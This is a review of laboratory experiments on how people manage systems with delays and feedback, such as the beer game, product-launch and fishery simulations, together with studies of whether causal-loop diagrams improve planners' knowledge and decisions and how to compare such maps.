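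Even then, a player might sensibly keep extra beer in case the other three players behaved foolishly. Turner, Goodman and colleagues (2020) review experiments on this risk in *Results of Beer Game Trials Played by Natural Resource Managers versus Students*. They report that the risk contributes to the bullwhip effect and that holding some extra stock can reduce the effect, although the instability persists. Large orders and late deliveries also seem to prompt players to hoard beer and order more than they need.

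In Sterman's *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), 49 people each played an investment game alone, running the industry that makes an economy's machines. The industry needs machines itself, so every order it places to expand adds to the demand it is trying to meet. The players included students, economists and several company presidents. They had no time limit and could see every figure in the system except future orders from outside the industry.

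In the third round, outside orders rose enough to increase total demand by 10%, and then stayed constant. With the best possible decisions, supply and demand would have come back into balance five rounds later. Only four players restored the balance within the game's 36 rounds. The average gap between demand and capacity was 31 times the optimum, or 23 times if one extreme player is left out. A typical player let capacity grow from 500 units to more than 1,600, stopped ordering, and then let it fall too far. Missing information and unpredictable teammates therefore cannot fully explain the results of the beer game.

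### Launching a product

The main difficulty in the beer game is a delay in a balancing loop. The simulation in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1992) also had a strong reinforcing loop. Players launched a new product and set its price and the company's target factory capacity every three months for ten simulated years. Sales grew by word of mouth until almost everyone who wanted the product had bought it, leaving only replacement sales.

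New capacity took about a year to arrive, so a company that expanded in step with its orders was likely to finish its factories just as sales collapsed. The company's faster deliveries and lower prices also brought the collapse closer by attracting more customers, who spread the word.

The players were 122 students at MIT's management school, many with several years of business experience. They had up to ten days to play five games as homework and earned bonus points for profits. Paich and Sterman varied the strength of word of mouth and how often customers replaced the product. If people misperceive feedback, they should fall further behind the benchmark when word of mouth is strong and replacement sales are low.

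The benchmark was a simple rule that aimed for half the market, projected recent growth forward, added capacity when orders piled up, and set the price 25% above cost. Although it made no allowance for the market filling up, it beat the players in 492 of 565 games, or 87%. Paich and Sterman had tuned two of its settings to these particular markets, which gave it an advantage no first-time player had.

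As predicted, the players fell furthest behind the rule when feedback was strongest. In the easiest market they made an average profit of $605 million, compared with $922 million for the rule. In the hardest they lost $121 million, while the rule made $229 million. The rule used the same tuned settings in every market, so its advantage over a beginner does not explain why the gap widened so much.

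One player in the hardest market kept a log. He planned to grow with the market. He soon needed more capacity, set a target of 500,000 units and vowed never to add any more. He repeated the vow at one million and at 1.5 million, then aimed for five million. Orders had already peaked at about 2.7 million. His capacity reached 3.7 million just as orders hit their lowest point, and by then he could not cover the cost of his empty factories. At worst, he had lost $475 million, and his last entry described the experience as "humiliating."

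Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, varied both the delay and the strength of feedback. Turner and colleagues, reviewing this literature, conclude that longer delays and stronger loops both tend to worsen results. An unaided official could therefore manage one policy much better than another that looks equally simple.

### A fishery without rivals

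In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, Moxnes (1998) gave each of 83 people, mostly from Norway's fisheries sector, sole control of a simulated stock of fish that nobody had fished before. Economists often explain overfishing by the tragedy of the commons, in which no boat owner gains by holding back because rivals will take the fish. Participants in the experiment had no rivals, so they had good reason to protect the stock.

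On average they still built up 60% too much fishing capacity and reduced the fish to 15% below the best level. They therefore did more damage to their investment than to the fish. Boats last for years, and a stock that nobody has fished gives good catches at first, so an owner who keeps buying boats until the catches disappoint will already have too many. Moxnes (2023), in *Challenges for sustainability*, later calls this habit "wait and see" and argues that it leads to both overinvestment and depletion.

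The experiment shows that property rights or quotas alone might not prevent a country from building too many boats, but it does not show that rivalry is harmless in real fisheries.

In Moxnes's *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, players set quotas for a reindeer herd in a district where earlier overgrazing had severely depleted the lichen that the animals eat. All of them kept too many reindeer. The lichen keeps shrinking as long as the herd eats more than grows back, even if a small cut in the herd looks like a step towards recovery. Regrowth may then slow too, because less lichen is left to grow. Moxnes attributes the players' decisions to static mental models, in which a herd of a given size always has the same effect on the pasture.

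### A simulated town and a simulated region

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner used much larger systems in the 1970s and 1980s. In one experiment, 12 people had almost unlimited power to improve life in Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa, over ten simulated years. Many improved medical care and the food supply, and at first this worked. But the population then grew faster than the harvests, and in most cases famine followed. The players had solved the immediate problem without considering how the solution would affect the number of people who needed food.

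In another experiment, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a small town with its own watch factory. The model had about 2,000 variables. The more successful mayors asked more often why things happened and tested their assumptions, while the less successful ones tended to jump from one subject to another or become absorbed in a minor problem. Intelligence test scores were poor predictors of success.

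These experiments resemble government more closely than a beer supply chain does, but their results are harder to interpret. The simulations have so many variables that nobody knows what the best mayor could have achieved, and a player might fail because they missed a feedback loop, lacked relevant knowledge or were overloaded. Paich and Sterman object that participants in many such studies had no training or experience relevant to their task, so they gave a business problem to management students.

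### Not seeing the loops, or not working them out

Turner and colleagues' review gives two reasons why people handle delays and feedback badly: their mental models are too simple, and they are poor at inferring how even a simple feedback system will behave. A player who blames customers for the swings has the first problem, having left out the loop through the player's own orders. A player with the second problem may know about the loop and still not foresee the surplus. A map can show policy makers a loop they have missed, but they cannot use it to calculate the loop's effects.

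Researchers cannot tell from players' bad decisions alone which fault caused them. A player who forgets the beer already on order may place the same order as one who remembers it but cannot work out how much it matters. To distinguish the two, researchers need to find out what the players were thinking, or tell them about the system's structure and see whether they still fail.

*The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), which recorded the reasons players gave for their decisions, reports that they were aware of the features that made their task complex but could not cope with them, whichever of two formats the researchers used to present the results. This points to the dynamics fault. So does the investment game, because Sterman had explained to the players how orders for machines increase the demand for machines, and the screen showed every order still to arrive.

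The best decision can feel wrong and be hard to make, even for someone who knows every loop and delay in the system. In the investment game, the player should stop ordering machines when the gap between demand and capacity is largest, because enough machines are already on the way. The second player in the beer example did something similar by placing only an ordinary order when the shelves were empty.

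But better information about structure sometimes helps. Turner and colleagues cite several experiments in which players improved when the researchers made the model more transparent. So both faults seem real, and their relative importance probably depends on the task.

### What people learn from practice

In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, Fu and Gonzalez (2006) dispute that people lack the mental capacity to manage such systems, arguing that otherwise nobody could control air traffic. In their first experiment, 20 people each played the beer game 20 times, making 1,040 ordering decisions per person. The average cost fell from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the last.

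Half of the players thought aloud during those three games. At first, they talked mostly about their own stock and the orders they had just received. Over time, they learned to consider the beer already on order, which Sterman's players had neglected. They mentioned it about twice in the first game and nearly seven times in the last. Remarks that planned ahead rose from 0.5 to 7 per game.

A second experiment suggests that a cluttered screen was part of the problem. Fu and Gonzalez removed most of the figures about other companies and left those that mattered for the player's orders. The average cost of the first game dropped to 218. The two groups were doing equally well by about the tenth game, so the simpler screen helped people learn faster but did not improve their eventual performance.

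This version of the game was easier. Each person played the distributor, while a computer ran the other three companies and passed on the orders it received, so panic could not spread from player to player. Players first had to repeat a short training game until they kept their costs down. Demand also followed the same sequence in every game, from four cases to eight, four, two and back to four, with each change coming within two weeks of its usual time. A player who remembered the sequence could prepare for it without understanding much about delays.

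Paich and Sterman could test for this because their markets differed in the strength of feedback. Their players also improved, from 13% of the benchmark profit in the first game to 63% in the fifth. If they had come to understand the loops, they should have improved most in the markets with the strongest loops, but they did not. Instead, they learned roughly how large the market would be. As the games went on, they paid less attention to current sales and built for the size they remembered, which would prepare them poorly for a product with a market ten times larger.

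Players might have learned more about the loops if they had played 20 games instead of five. People can also control a system well without being able to explain it, as they do when riding a bicycle. Both studies found that practice improves results in a familiar situation, but neither shows that the skill carries over when the situation changes greatly.

Practice also requires quick results. An air traffic controller sees the effect of an instruction within minutes and gives many instructions in a shift. A nursing planner who waited three years for each policy to produce graduates would need 60 years to try 20 policies one after another.

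### What markets can correct

A market might correct some of these errors without anyone understanding them. When a product is scarce, its price rises, which discourages buyers and slows the boom. When there is too much of it, the price falls, which helps clear the surplus. These price changes add a balancing loop that acts faster than companies can build or close factories.

Kampmann and Sterman, in *Do markets mitigate misperceptions of feedback in dynamic tasks?*, tested this idea in experimental markets and found that flexible prices reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. In the product launch, players had to set the price themselves. They kept it close to the competitor's even when they had more orders than they could fill, which gave up profit and fed the boom. They also cut it too little when their factories stood empty.

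Governments can rely less on this correction. When a country with a national pay scale trains too few nurses, their pay does not rise automatically, and a public pension system has no competitor to copy. A ministry that suppresses a price signal needs another way to notice a shortage or surplus early.

### From the game to the office

Experience in the relevant industry does not seem to improve performance. Turner and colleagues compared 38 beer game teams of mostly ranchers, farm managers and conservation professionals with six teams of mostly undergraduates. The professionals were about 46 years old on average and generally had at least 15 years' experience of work in which crops and herds take years to respond. Their teams' costs averaged $4,988, compared with $3,623 for the student teams, though with only six student teams this difference could easily be due to chance. Across all 44 teams,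 costs were 23.5 times Sterman's benchmark.

After their stocks recovered, the students running factories ordered about five cases a week and the professionals about 14, even though customers were buying eight. Turner and colleagues suggest that the professionals, who were older, kept placing the large orders that had cleared their backlog. They also discuss age-related changes in learning as a possible explanation, but this is speculative because the two groups differed in much more than age.

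Time and data alone do not solve the problem either. The investment game had no time limit, and the product launch gave players a spreadsheet of 19 variables and graphs of anything they wanted to see. But players had no colleague to check their reasoning and no model on which to test a decision beforehand. An official usually has such a colleague and may have such a model.

Sterman finds it "not credible" that individual managers forget what they have on order. A real company has a purchasing department that keeps track. He suggests that the neglect happens across a whole industry, where each company knows its own plans but not its rivals'. Ten developers may each see a shortage of offices and start a building, without anyone counting the total. He notes that commercial construction, farm commodities and electronic components all have long delays and poor knowledge of other people's plans,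 and are prone to instability. The same could happen if dozens of universities each expanded their nursing courses in response to one national shortage.

American industrial figures fit the pattern of the beer game. Between 1947 and 1987, the production of materials typically strayed about 10% from its trend, compared with about 6% for consumer goods. Fu and Gonzalez list several possible causes besides misperception, such as companies ordering once a month instead of daily, buying early when prices are low, or exaggerating their orders because they expect the supplier to ration a scarce product. The last two can be sensible decisions for a company.

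Paich and Sterman also give the example of Atari, the video game company, whose annual sales grew from $35 million in 1976 to more than $2 billion before it lost $539 million in 1983. This closely resembles the failed product launches in their experiment, though bad products or strong rivals can also make a company collapse.

Officials who rely on specialists may do better than people who play alone. In a laboratory experiment that Moxnes reported in 2023, proactive expert advice counteracted the "wait and see" habit in managing a natural resource. Such advice has to come before the trouble is visible, when a minister has least reason to want it. The adviser also has to understand the system, which is hard to judge from experience alone, since the company presidents, fishery professionals and ranch managers in these games seemed well qualified and still did poorly.

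## Experiments on whether diagrams improve judgment

A beer game player who blames customers for a surplus might learn from a map that the player's own orders caused it. How much a map helps depends greatly on who draws it, because people who draw their own have to think about every link but may get many wrong, while those given a correct map may barely look at it. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly with students and with simulations like the ones in the management games. They usually measure how well people know the system's structure afterwards and how well they control it, and maps have improved knowledge more often than control.

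### Drawing a map

The most discouraging result comes from a simulated shirt factory. In *Does visualization enhance complex problem solving?*, Öllinger and colleagues (2015) had 91 people run the factory. Some drew causal maps, some took written notes and some did neither. Those who drew maps lost the most, about 72,800 in the simulation's currency, compared with 48,000 for the note-takers and 29,600 for those who did neither. Only about half of the arrows on the maps were right.

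The people who drew maps did worse than those who neither drew maps nor took notes. This was the only statistically significant difference, so the experiment does not show that maps are worse than notes. The groups also spent unequal amounts of time exploring the factory, and players of such simulations improve with practice, so drawing may not account for the whole difference.

Drawing had a better effect in a much smaller system. Blech and Funke (2006), in *Zur Reaktivität von Kausaldiagramm-Analysen beim komplexen Problemlösen*, asked 64 people, mostly psychology students in Heidelberg, to manage a simulated ecosystem with six variables. Participants set the amounts of poison, pest-eating animals and fertiliser, and tried to bring beetles, leaves and water pollution to target levels. They played five rounds. After each round, one group of 16 filled in a diagram printed with the names of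 the six variables, adding arrows, signs and, if they could, the strength of each link. The other participants took a memory test, filled in a mood questionnaire or went straight on to the next round. After the last round, everyone filled in a diagram.

The students who had drawn throughout scored 0.82 on an index that rewards correct links and penalises wrong ones, while those with no extra task scored 0.51. The students who drew also came closest to the targets, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Practice may explain part of their higher knowledge score, since they had already filled in the same diagram four times.

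The ecosystem's six variables allow only 30 arrows from one variable to another. The shirt factory has about two dozen variables, which allow more than 500, so a beginner has far more chances to go wrong. The ecosystem had four or six links, depending on the version. Only one of them formed a loop, from a variable back to itself, so the experiment tested whether people could find links but hardly tested whether they could follow feedback.

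Thinking about a larger system's structure is not necessarily harmful. Blech and Funke cite an experiment by Süß, Kersting and Oberauer (1993) that used a tailoring simulation like the shirt factory. People who began with a verbal test of their knowledge initially managed the business somewhat better than people who took no test. The test may have prompted them to form hypotheses without requiring them to draw a whole map.

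### Why knowledge did not become control

Among all the students who managed the ecosystem, those who knew more about its structure also controlled it better, with a correlation of 0.64. This correlation could arise because able students do well at both tasks, in which case teaching the structure to a weaker student might do little to improve their control.

Blech and Funke discuss two other explanations. First, people can often steer a system using general rules and everyday knowledge, such as that poison kills beetles, without working out its structure. Second, an experiment by Preußler (1996) suggests that knowledge of structure improves control only if people acquire it beforehand, in a setting close to the task. The Heidelberg students had targets to meet from the first round, so they were learning the system while steering it. If Preußler is right, planners would gain more from mapping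 a nursing shortage before they set the intake than during a staffing crisis.

### An experiment in which drawing helped

Capelo and Dias (2009), in *A feedback learning and mental models perspective on strategic decision making*, found a benefit in both knowledge and results. Their 73 participants came from a Lisbon business school and a Portuguese oil company. In a simulation, each ran a mobile telephone company for seven years, making decisions every six months. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One saw financial figures, another saw a wider set of indicators that included customers, operations and staff, and the third saw the wider set and also worked on a map of 14 concepts.

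Each participant built a map from their own beliefs. They first rated how closely the concepts were related, and a computer procedure turned the ratings into a network. They then added arrows, removed links they no longer believed in and inserted new ones, and kept revising the map as they played.

| Group | Match between person's links and the simulation's (0 to 1) | Correct forecasts | Average value created |
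|---|---|---|---|
| Financial figures | 0.25 | 57% | 329 |
| Wider indicators | 0.30 | 60% | 310 |
| Wider indicators and own map | 0.44 | 74% | 628 |

Participants with maps created about twice as much value as the others. More information alone made no difference, which suggests participants needed help organising what they saw.

The comparison was not quite fair, however, because the people with maps attended an extra session, in which they read the business case and considered all 91 pairs of concepts before playing. The others rated the pairs only after the game. The researchers also scored the map group's knowledge on the maps they had been revising, but everyone else's on networks that the computer derived from their ratings. This difference in scoring casts doubt on the figures for matching links but not on the forecasts or the value created. The extra session could have improved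 all three. Capelo and Dias therefore found that an additional session followed by repeated work on one's own map can help a great deal. To isolate the effect of the map, they would have had to give the other participants an equally long session without one.

### Receiving a correct map

If wrong arrows are the main problem, a correct map should solve it. In *Testing the Effects of a System Dynamics Decision Aid*, Gary and Wood (2007) had 99 business undergraduates play a modified version of the product launch game six times. They gave about half of the students a causal-loop diagram of the whole simulation. After exercises on how to use it, these students could open the diagram during the first three games and click on any variable or arrow for an explanation. The game had an easier version and a harder one, which added a marketing budget and a competitor.

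After the third game, everyone took a test without the diagram. Half of the score was for identifying links and their signs, and half was for using a graph of one variable to work out how another would behave. Random guessing would have scored about 0.36 out of 2. Profits are shown here as a percentage of a high benchmark that the researchers found by computer search.

| Version | Diagram | Knowledge | Profit, game 1 | Profit, game 3 | Profit, game 6 |
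|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Yes | 1.15 | 44% | 54% | 66% |
| Easier | No | 0.89 | 37% | 56% | 63% |
| Harder | Yes | 1.11 | −44% | 17% | 34% |
| Harder | No | 1.06 | −13% | 9% | 17% |

The diagram improved students' knowledge, but almost entirely in the easier version. It had no significant effect on profits in either version. Students who knew more earned more in the last three games, so Gary and Wood suggest that the diagram may help indirectly by improving knowledge. That is possible, but the diagram's overall effect on profits across the six games, without adjusting for knowledge, was not significant either.

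In the harder version, the diagram may have helped after a delay. Students who had it started with much larger losses than the others but finished with twice the profit, three games after the researchers had taken the diagram away. They may have needed time to absorb it, but with about two dozen students in each group, the reversal could also be chance.

A simulation of the oil industry produced the opposite pattern, an early lead that disappeared. Langley (1995), in *Building Cognitive Feedback into a Microworld Learning Environment*, had 64 management postgraduates in London decide how much new production capacity to approve in each of 25 simulated years. They played six games over two weeks. In the first three games, some could open a loop diagram with explanations of each variable, some could open advice on how to make the decision, some could open both, and the rest had neither.

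The students with help earned more in the first three games, but by the sixth the others had almost caught up. In the diagram group, 56% beat the benchmark in games three and four and 35% did in game six, a drop of only about three people in a group of about 16. The students also made surprisingly little use of the help. They looked at it for an average of seven minutes during the first game, which took about 80 minutes, and for less than a minute and a half during the third.

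Langley and Morecroft (2004), in *Performance and learning in a simulation of oil industry dynamics*, report a similar result with this design. Students with information about the system's structure did better in the first two games, but later all the groups levelled off about 30% below the benchmark. The diagram apparently helped students learn quickly what the others learned by playing.

Such a head start matters little in a game, where players can try again without consequences. It could matter more to a nursing planner, who has no chance to practise. But the students received a diagram of a system whose structure the researchers knew exactly, and no such diagram is available to the planner.

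Other kinds of structural information have also helped. In an experiment by Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid (1993), cited by Gary and Wood, people managed a simulated software project. Those who received information about how the project's variables were related did better than those who received decision rules or saw only their results.

### When the diagram contains everything needed

A small experiment with a stock-and-flow diagram shows how hard it can be to use a model's structure to make a decision. In *How best to present model structure to decision makers?*, Schoenberg asked 17 people recruited online to regulate an imaginary fuel called flubnium by choosing how efficiently the economy would use it, so that energy supply matched demand. Greater efficiency yields more energy from the same fuel, but it also encourages people to use more energy.

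At the start, supply was 50 and demand was 100. The supply of fuel would grow by a fifth of the gap, to 60, before the next step. Each additional unit of efficiency would add 50 to demand. For an efficiency of E, therefore,

energy supply = 60E

energy demand = 100 + 50(E − 1)

Supply and demand are equal when E is 5, at 300 units each. Doubling the efficiency would leave supply at 120 and demand at 150, although it looks like the obvious answer when demand is twice supply.

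Participants had all the numbers, needed only arithmetic and could try again. To guard against lucky guesses, Schoenberg counted a success only if the person also solved the problem with new numbers. One of the eight people with a stock-and-flow diagram succeeded, as did three of the nine with an interactive tool for exploring the model's links. The samples were too small to show which aid was better, and no group worked without an aid or with a causal-loop diagram. Still, 13 of the 17 failed despite having a correct picture of the system, which fits Turner and colleagues' point that people are poor at inferring how even a simple system will behave.

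### A test with police and municipal staff

Few of these experiments involved people who work on public policy. One that did was *Do Causal Loop Diagrams Stimulate the Use of Information and Systems Thinking?* (Veldhuis, Smits-Clijsen and colleagues, 2024), in which 14 Dutch police and municipal professionals discussed youth crime, a problem they knew from their work. Some read a written analysis and then saw a causal-loop diagram, while the others saw the diagram first. With each format, participants thought aloud about why youth crime was rising in a neighbourhood and what an intervention would do. The researchers counted how many of the diagram's variables participants mentioned and how often they used skills such as thinking in loops or considering change over time.

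People who saw the diagram after the text mentioned more variables and used more of these skills than they had with the text alone, while people who read the text after seeing the diagram did not improve. Practice cannot easily explain this difference, since both groups did the task twice. But the diagram alone was no better than the text alone, and the professionals used few systems-thinking skills in either condition.

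A ministry that wants to use a map should therefore probably send both the map and a written explanation. The evidence for this is thin. The sample was small, and a person looking at a diagram can mention more variables just by reading out their names. Veldhuis and colleagues also did not test whether anyone chose a better intervention.

### Maps and group decisions

Officials often encounter maps in group model building, a workshop in which the people involved in a problem build a map or simulation model with a facilitator. In *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*, McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues compared 13 five-person groups that built a causal-loop diagram with a facilitator and 13 that worked without support. They asked all 130 participants to rate how their group had reached its decision, and ran the decisions through a simulation. Neither kind of group did better overall,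 but the facilitator's experience and factors related to gender made a difference.

In a later experiment, McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2018) tried to isolate the effect of the map. In their paper, *Potential benefits of model use in group model building*, participants played department managers at an American magazine, the *Saturday Evening Post*. They were given a hidden profile task, a method from social psychology in which each member of a group has some information that the others lack. A manager may know only one part of a feedback loop, for example, and nobody can see the whole loop until the members pool what they know.

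The participants worked under four conditions:

- some received only the minutes of a meeting;
- some built a causal-loop diagram;
- some received a finished diagram;
- some received a finished diagram and all the information from the start.

Using a map had no effect on how well people understood the system's structure, how important they considered the critical information, or how confident they were in their decisions. Even people who had both the diagram and full information did no better, so missing facts cannot have been the only obstacle.

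One result in favour of drawing is that, among the people who built a diagram, those who understood the structure better also attached more importance to the critical information and were more confident. Drawing may help people recognise how much they understand, which would be useful in a committee where the most confident member often prevails. But the result is a correlation within one of the four conditions and may only reflect differences in ability or effort.

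The method's name is misleading here because nobody in this experiment took part in a group discussion. *Potential benefits of using a causal loop diagram in group model building*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that 93 business students worked alone and imagined that they belonged to a group. They could not question a colleague's arrow or learn from an argument that two departments each knew about a different half of a feedback loop. The experiment is evidence about whether maps help people think on their own, and only indirect evidence about workshops.

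### Teaching people to think with maps

Perhaps people need to learn the method before it can help them. The courses that reduced errors about accumulation lasted weeks or months, while most participants in the map experiments received a few exercises or a page of instructions.

*The Impact of System Models on Systems Thinking* (2025) reports a classroom trial with 293 fourth-graders in Germany. Some took five lessons about climate change, while a control group took the tests without the lessons. In the last two lessons, pairs of pupils worked with one of three aids: a circle of variables joined by signed arrows, a similar circle with pictures of developments over the next 100 years, or a simulation app with sliders.

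All the taught groups improved much more than the control group on a test of systems thinking. The advantage was 1.24 standard deviations for the plain circle, 1.13 for the circle with pictures of the future and 0.84 for the app, all above the 0.8 conventionally considered large. The differences among the three aids were not significant, although the paper's abstract reports higher learning gains from the arrow diagrams than from the app.

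The trial shows that nine- and ten-year-olds can learn to follow chains such as the one from eating meat to greenhouse gases, higher temperatures and melting ice, but not that the diagrams caused the improvement. All the taught groups had the same three introductory lessons on systems and climate, and no group had those lessons without a diagram or an app afterwards. The test also included tasks like those the pupils had practised. The designers left out much of the climate's complexity because feedback loops are hard for children of this age, so the trial provides little evidence about the errors adult managers make.

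Training can also focus on what different systems have in common. *Promoting thinking in terms of causal structures* describes an intervention by Goldwater and Gentner (2015) in which people studied explanations of causal models and compared situations from unrelated fields that shared a model. Afterwards they were more sensitive to causal structure. This supports the hope that people can learn to recognise archetypes, but recognising "fixes that fail" in a hospital's agency spending is only a first step towards deciding how much to spend.

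### The experiments compared

| Study | Size of system | Who drew the map | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Öllinger and colleagues | About two dozen variables | Participants | Money lost; correct arrows | Worse than with neither map nor notes; about half of arrows right |
| Blech and Funke | 6 variables, 4 or 6 links | Participants, with names supplied | Knowledge; distance from targets | Better knowledge; no significant gain in control |
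| Capelo and Dias | 14 concepts | Participants, starting from their own ratings | Knowledge; forecasts; value created | Better on all three, but with an extra session |
| Gary and Wood | 2 or 3 decisions per quarter | Researchers | Knowledge; profit | Better knowledge, mainly in the easier version; no significant gain in profit |
| Langley and Morecroft | Oil industry simulation | Researchers | Financial performance | Better in the first two games only |
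| McCardle-Keurentjes and colleagues, 26 groups | One strategic problem | Groups with a facilitator | Ratings of the process; simulated decisions | No overall winner |
| McCardle-Keurentjes and colleagues (2018) | A magazine's departments | Participants or researchers | Understanding; use of information; confidence | No effect |
| Veldhuis and colleagues | Youth crime | Researchers | Variables mentioned; thinking skills | Better after a text; alone, no better than a text |
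| *The Impact of System Models on Systems Thinking* | Six human influences on climate, four effects | Researchers, within lessons | Test of systems thinking | Better than no lessons; no significant difference from the app |

The table does not show that people should always be given maps or always draw their own. In the two experiments where drawing most clearly improved knowledge, people worked with small systems, were given the variables' names and revised their maps repeatedly. That combination may make drawing worthwhile, but no experiment has varied these features one at a time.

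### Explaining the weak effect on decisions

Small samples are part of the explanation. In the sixth product launch game, students with a diagram earned about 10 percentage points more of the benchmark profit than those without one, averaged across the two versions. But profits varied so much between players that an experiment of this size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the benefit is about 19 points or more. Blech and Funke also planned their experiment to detect strong effects. These studies cannot rule out a moderate benefit from maps, but they make it unlikely that a map routinely makes a beginner's decisions much better.

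The evidence is weaker for the popular explanation of mental load, which holds that a diagram full of arrows uses up the attention people need for the task. Gary and Wood asked their students to rate the simulation's difficulty from 1 to 9. Those with the diagram rated it slightly easier than those without, but the difference was not significant, and the ratings did not predict how much a student learned. Students rated the difficulty of the diagram itself at 4.78, near the middle of the scale. The researchers think this was demanding enough to matter and recommend starting with a simpler diagram, much as Sterman advises presenting a map in stages. The advice is sensible, but their measurements give it little support.

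Fixation on a wrong map could explain the shirt factory's losses. Someone who has drawn an arrow from advertising to sales may keep spending on advertising after the figures no longer justify it. With half of the arrows wrong, many such mistakes were possible. But a person without a map can hold the same false belief, and the experiment did not show that drawing made people cling to it. A direct test would have everyone draw a map but only some people correct theirs against the results.

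Most participants were also new to the method and to the industry they were running. An experienced modeller would draw fewer false arrows and might get more from a correct diagram. Knowing the problem well is not enough, judging by the police and municipal staff, who were familiar with youth crime but had little training in reading the map.

The simplest explanation is that players cannot work out from the signs alone how many factories to build or how much oil capacity to approve. A correct map should therefore raise scores on questions about links more than it raises profits, as happened in the easier version of the product launch. Profits may even be an unfair measure of a map meant to help people notice a side effect or reject an impossible plan, uses that few of the experiments tested.

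### What a facilitator might add

A skilled facilitator does things that a diagram on a screen cannot. In McCardle-Keurentjes and colleagues' account of group model building, the facilitator draws out what each person knows, stops dominant members from taking over and keeps the discussion on the problem. The group should end with a shared understanding and a commitment to carry out its decision. An experiment in which people work alone for an hour on an imaginary company cannot test whether any of this happens, or whether a hospital's finance director and head nurse would correct each other's arrows.

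Facilitation does not necessarily make diagrams effective either. In the experiment with 26 groups, those that built a diagram also had a facilitator, while the others had neither. If the diagram groups had done clearly better, the cause could have been the diagram, the facilitator or the special attention they received (the Hawthorne effect). The same problem affects the favourable ratings that participants give to real workshops.

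A better experiment would give every group a similarly experienced facilitator, the same information and the same amount of time, but have only half the groups draw a map. It would need many more than 13 groups of each kind, because a group counts as one case when its members decide together. Researchers would also have to run it long enough for the groups to revise their maps, and judge the decisions by something other than how satisfied the groups felt.

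## Whether different people and machines draw the same map

In most of the map experiments, the researchers knew which arrows were right. A ministry doesn't, but it can check whether people who study the same problem separately draw the same map. If they don't, the arrows may depend more on who drew them than on how the system works. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two officials from the same department may make the same mistake.

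### Comparing two maps

Suppose three managers each map why their hospital keeps losing nurses.

- Asha: nurses in post −→ workload +→ resignations −→ nurses in post
- Ben: staffing level −→ work per nurse +→ burnout +→ people quitting −→ staffing level
- Carol: nurses in post −→ workload −→ resignations −→ nurses in post

Carol believes nurses put off leaving when their colleagues are under pressure. To compare the maps, a researcher first matches variables that mean the same thing, such as "staffing level" and "nurses in post". The researcher then counts the arrows that join the same variables in the same direction, checks their signs, and compares the loops.

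| Compared with Asha's map | Shared variables | Shared arrows | Shared arrows with the same sign | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's | 3 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Reinforcing, like Asha's |
| Carol's | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Balancing, unlike Asha's |

Ben agrees with Asha that the shortage feeds itself and has only added a step, while Carol thinks the shortage slows resignations. Yet by a count of arrows, Carol's map is much closer to Asha's than Ben's is. *Mental model comparison* points out that the usual measures don't account for extra steps like Ben's, so they exaggerate the difference between maps drawn at different levels of detail. The method in *Mental models of dynamic systems are different* replaces each chain of arrows with a single arrow that keeps the chain's overall sign and any delay. Ben's route through burnout then becomes one plus arrow from workload to resignations,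 and his map matches Asha's completely.

How similar two maps appear can depend heavily on the measure used. In *What's in a mental model of a dynamic system?*, Schaffernicht and Groesser (2009) compared two textbook maps of a company whose growth strains its capacity. One map had 8 variables and 11 arrows, and the other had 13 variables and 17 arrows. They shared 6 variables but only 3 arrows. By the distance ratio, an established measure, the maps had 22 of roughly 200 possible differences, which makes them look about 90% alike. By a measure based only on arrows, they were 27% or 18% alike, depending on which map served as the reference. Yet both maps contained the same four named loops.

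The distance ratio makes the maps look more alike than they are because an arrow missing from both counts as agreement. Fifteen variables allow 210 arrows, and only 25 appeared on either map. A single missing arrow would also barely change the ratio, even if it broke a loop. *A Comprehensive Method for Comparing Mental Models of Dynamic Systems* (Schaffernicht and Grösser, 2011) later introduced a method that scores elements, loops and whole maps separately.

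Matching the names also takes judgement, and software does it imperfectly. In *Measuring Similarity in Causal Graphs*, Liu, Yang and Jalali (2025) changed "student enrollment" on a small map to "student attendance". A measure designed to capture meaning still rated the two maps' wording 0.95 out of 1, although students can enrol and never attend. When they used "number of ice creams" instead, the score was 0.73, perhaps because the rest of the map had not changed. One of their measures of structure, which uses only signs, gave a score of 0.95 to a map that had almost nothing in common with the original. They recommend using several measures. For a policy group, a list of the arrows that differ between two maps would probably be more useful than any score.

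### How far people agree

People agree well when the task leaves them little to decide. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), a second person who copied 37 published causal diagrams missed 22 of their 879 arrows and added 5. For *iTAG* (2026), 11 people judged which concepts on a fixed list caused which others in a text. Their agreement was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

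Agreement was much lower when people had to find the causes and effects themselves. In *ClimateCause*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) gave two linguistics experts 11 statements from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. The experts agreed completely on which statements contained a causal claim. They agreed slightly less than chance would predict on which words signalled the claim, and little better on the other details. Unfamiliar abbreviations and vague instructions caused many of the differences, and each expert usually accepted the other's links after an explanation. The sample is small, but the results suggest that someone drafting a map alone misses links they would accept from someone else.

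Those experts were reading the same text, but maps for policy often draw on people's own knowledge, which leaves more room for difference. *The importance of eliciting stakeholders' system boundary perceptions for problem structuring* (Pluchinotta, Salvia and Zimmermann, 2022) describes workshops about the regeneration of Thamesmead, a district of south-east London. Local organisations first agreed to ask how to sustain and improve the quality of the area's buildings, water and green space. Four people from local government, a water company, an environmental group and the Environment Agency then drew one map, and four from a housing association drew another.

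The environment group's map had 246 arrows, and its most connected variable was the recreational use of nature. The housing association's map had 220, and its most connected variable was the investment programme. The housing association's map included 23 variables about governance, while the environment group's had one, funding. Only the environment group drew the loop in which more visitors reduce biodiversity, which makes the green space less attractive to visitors.

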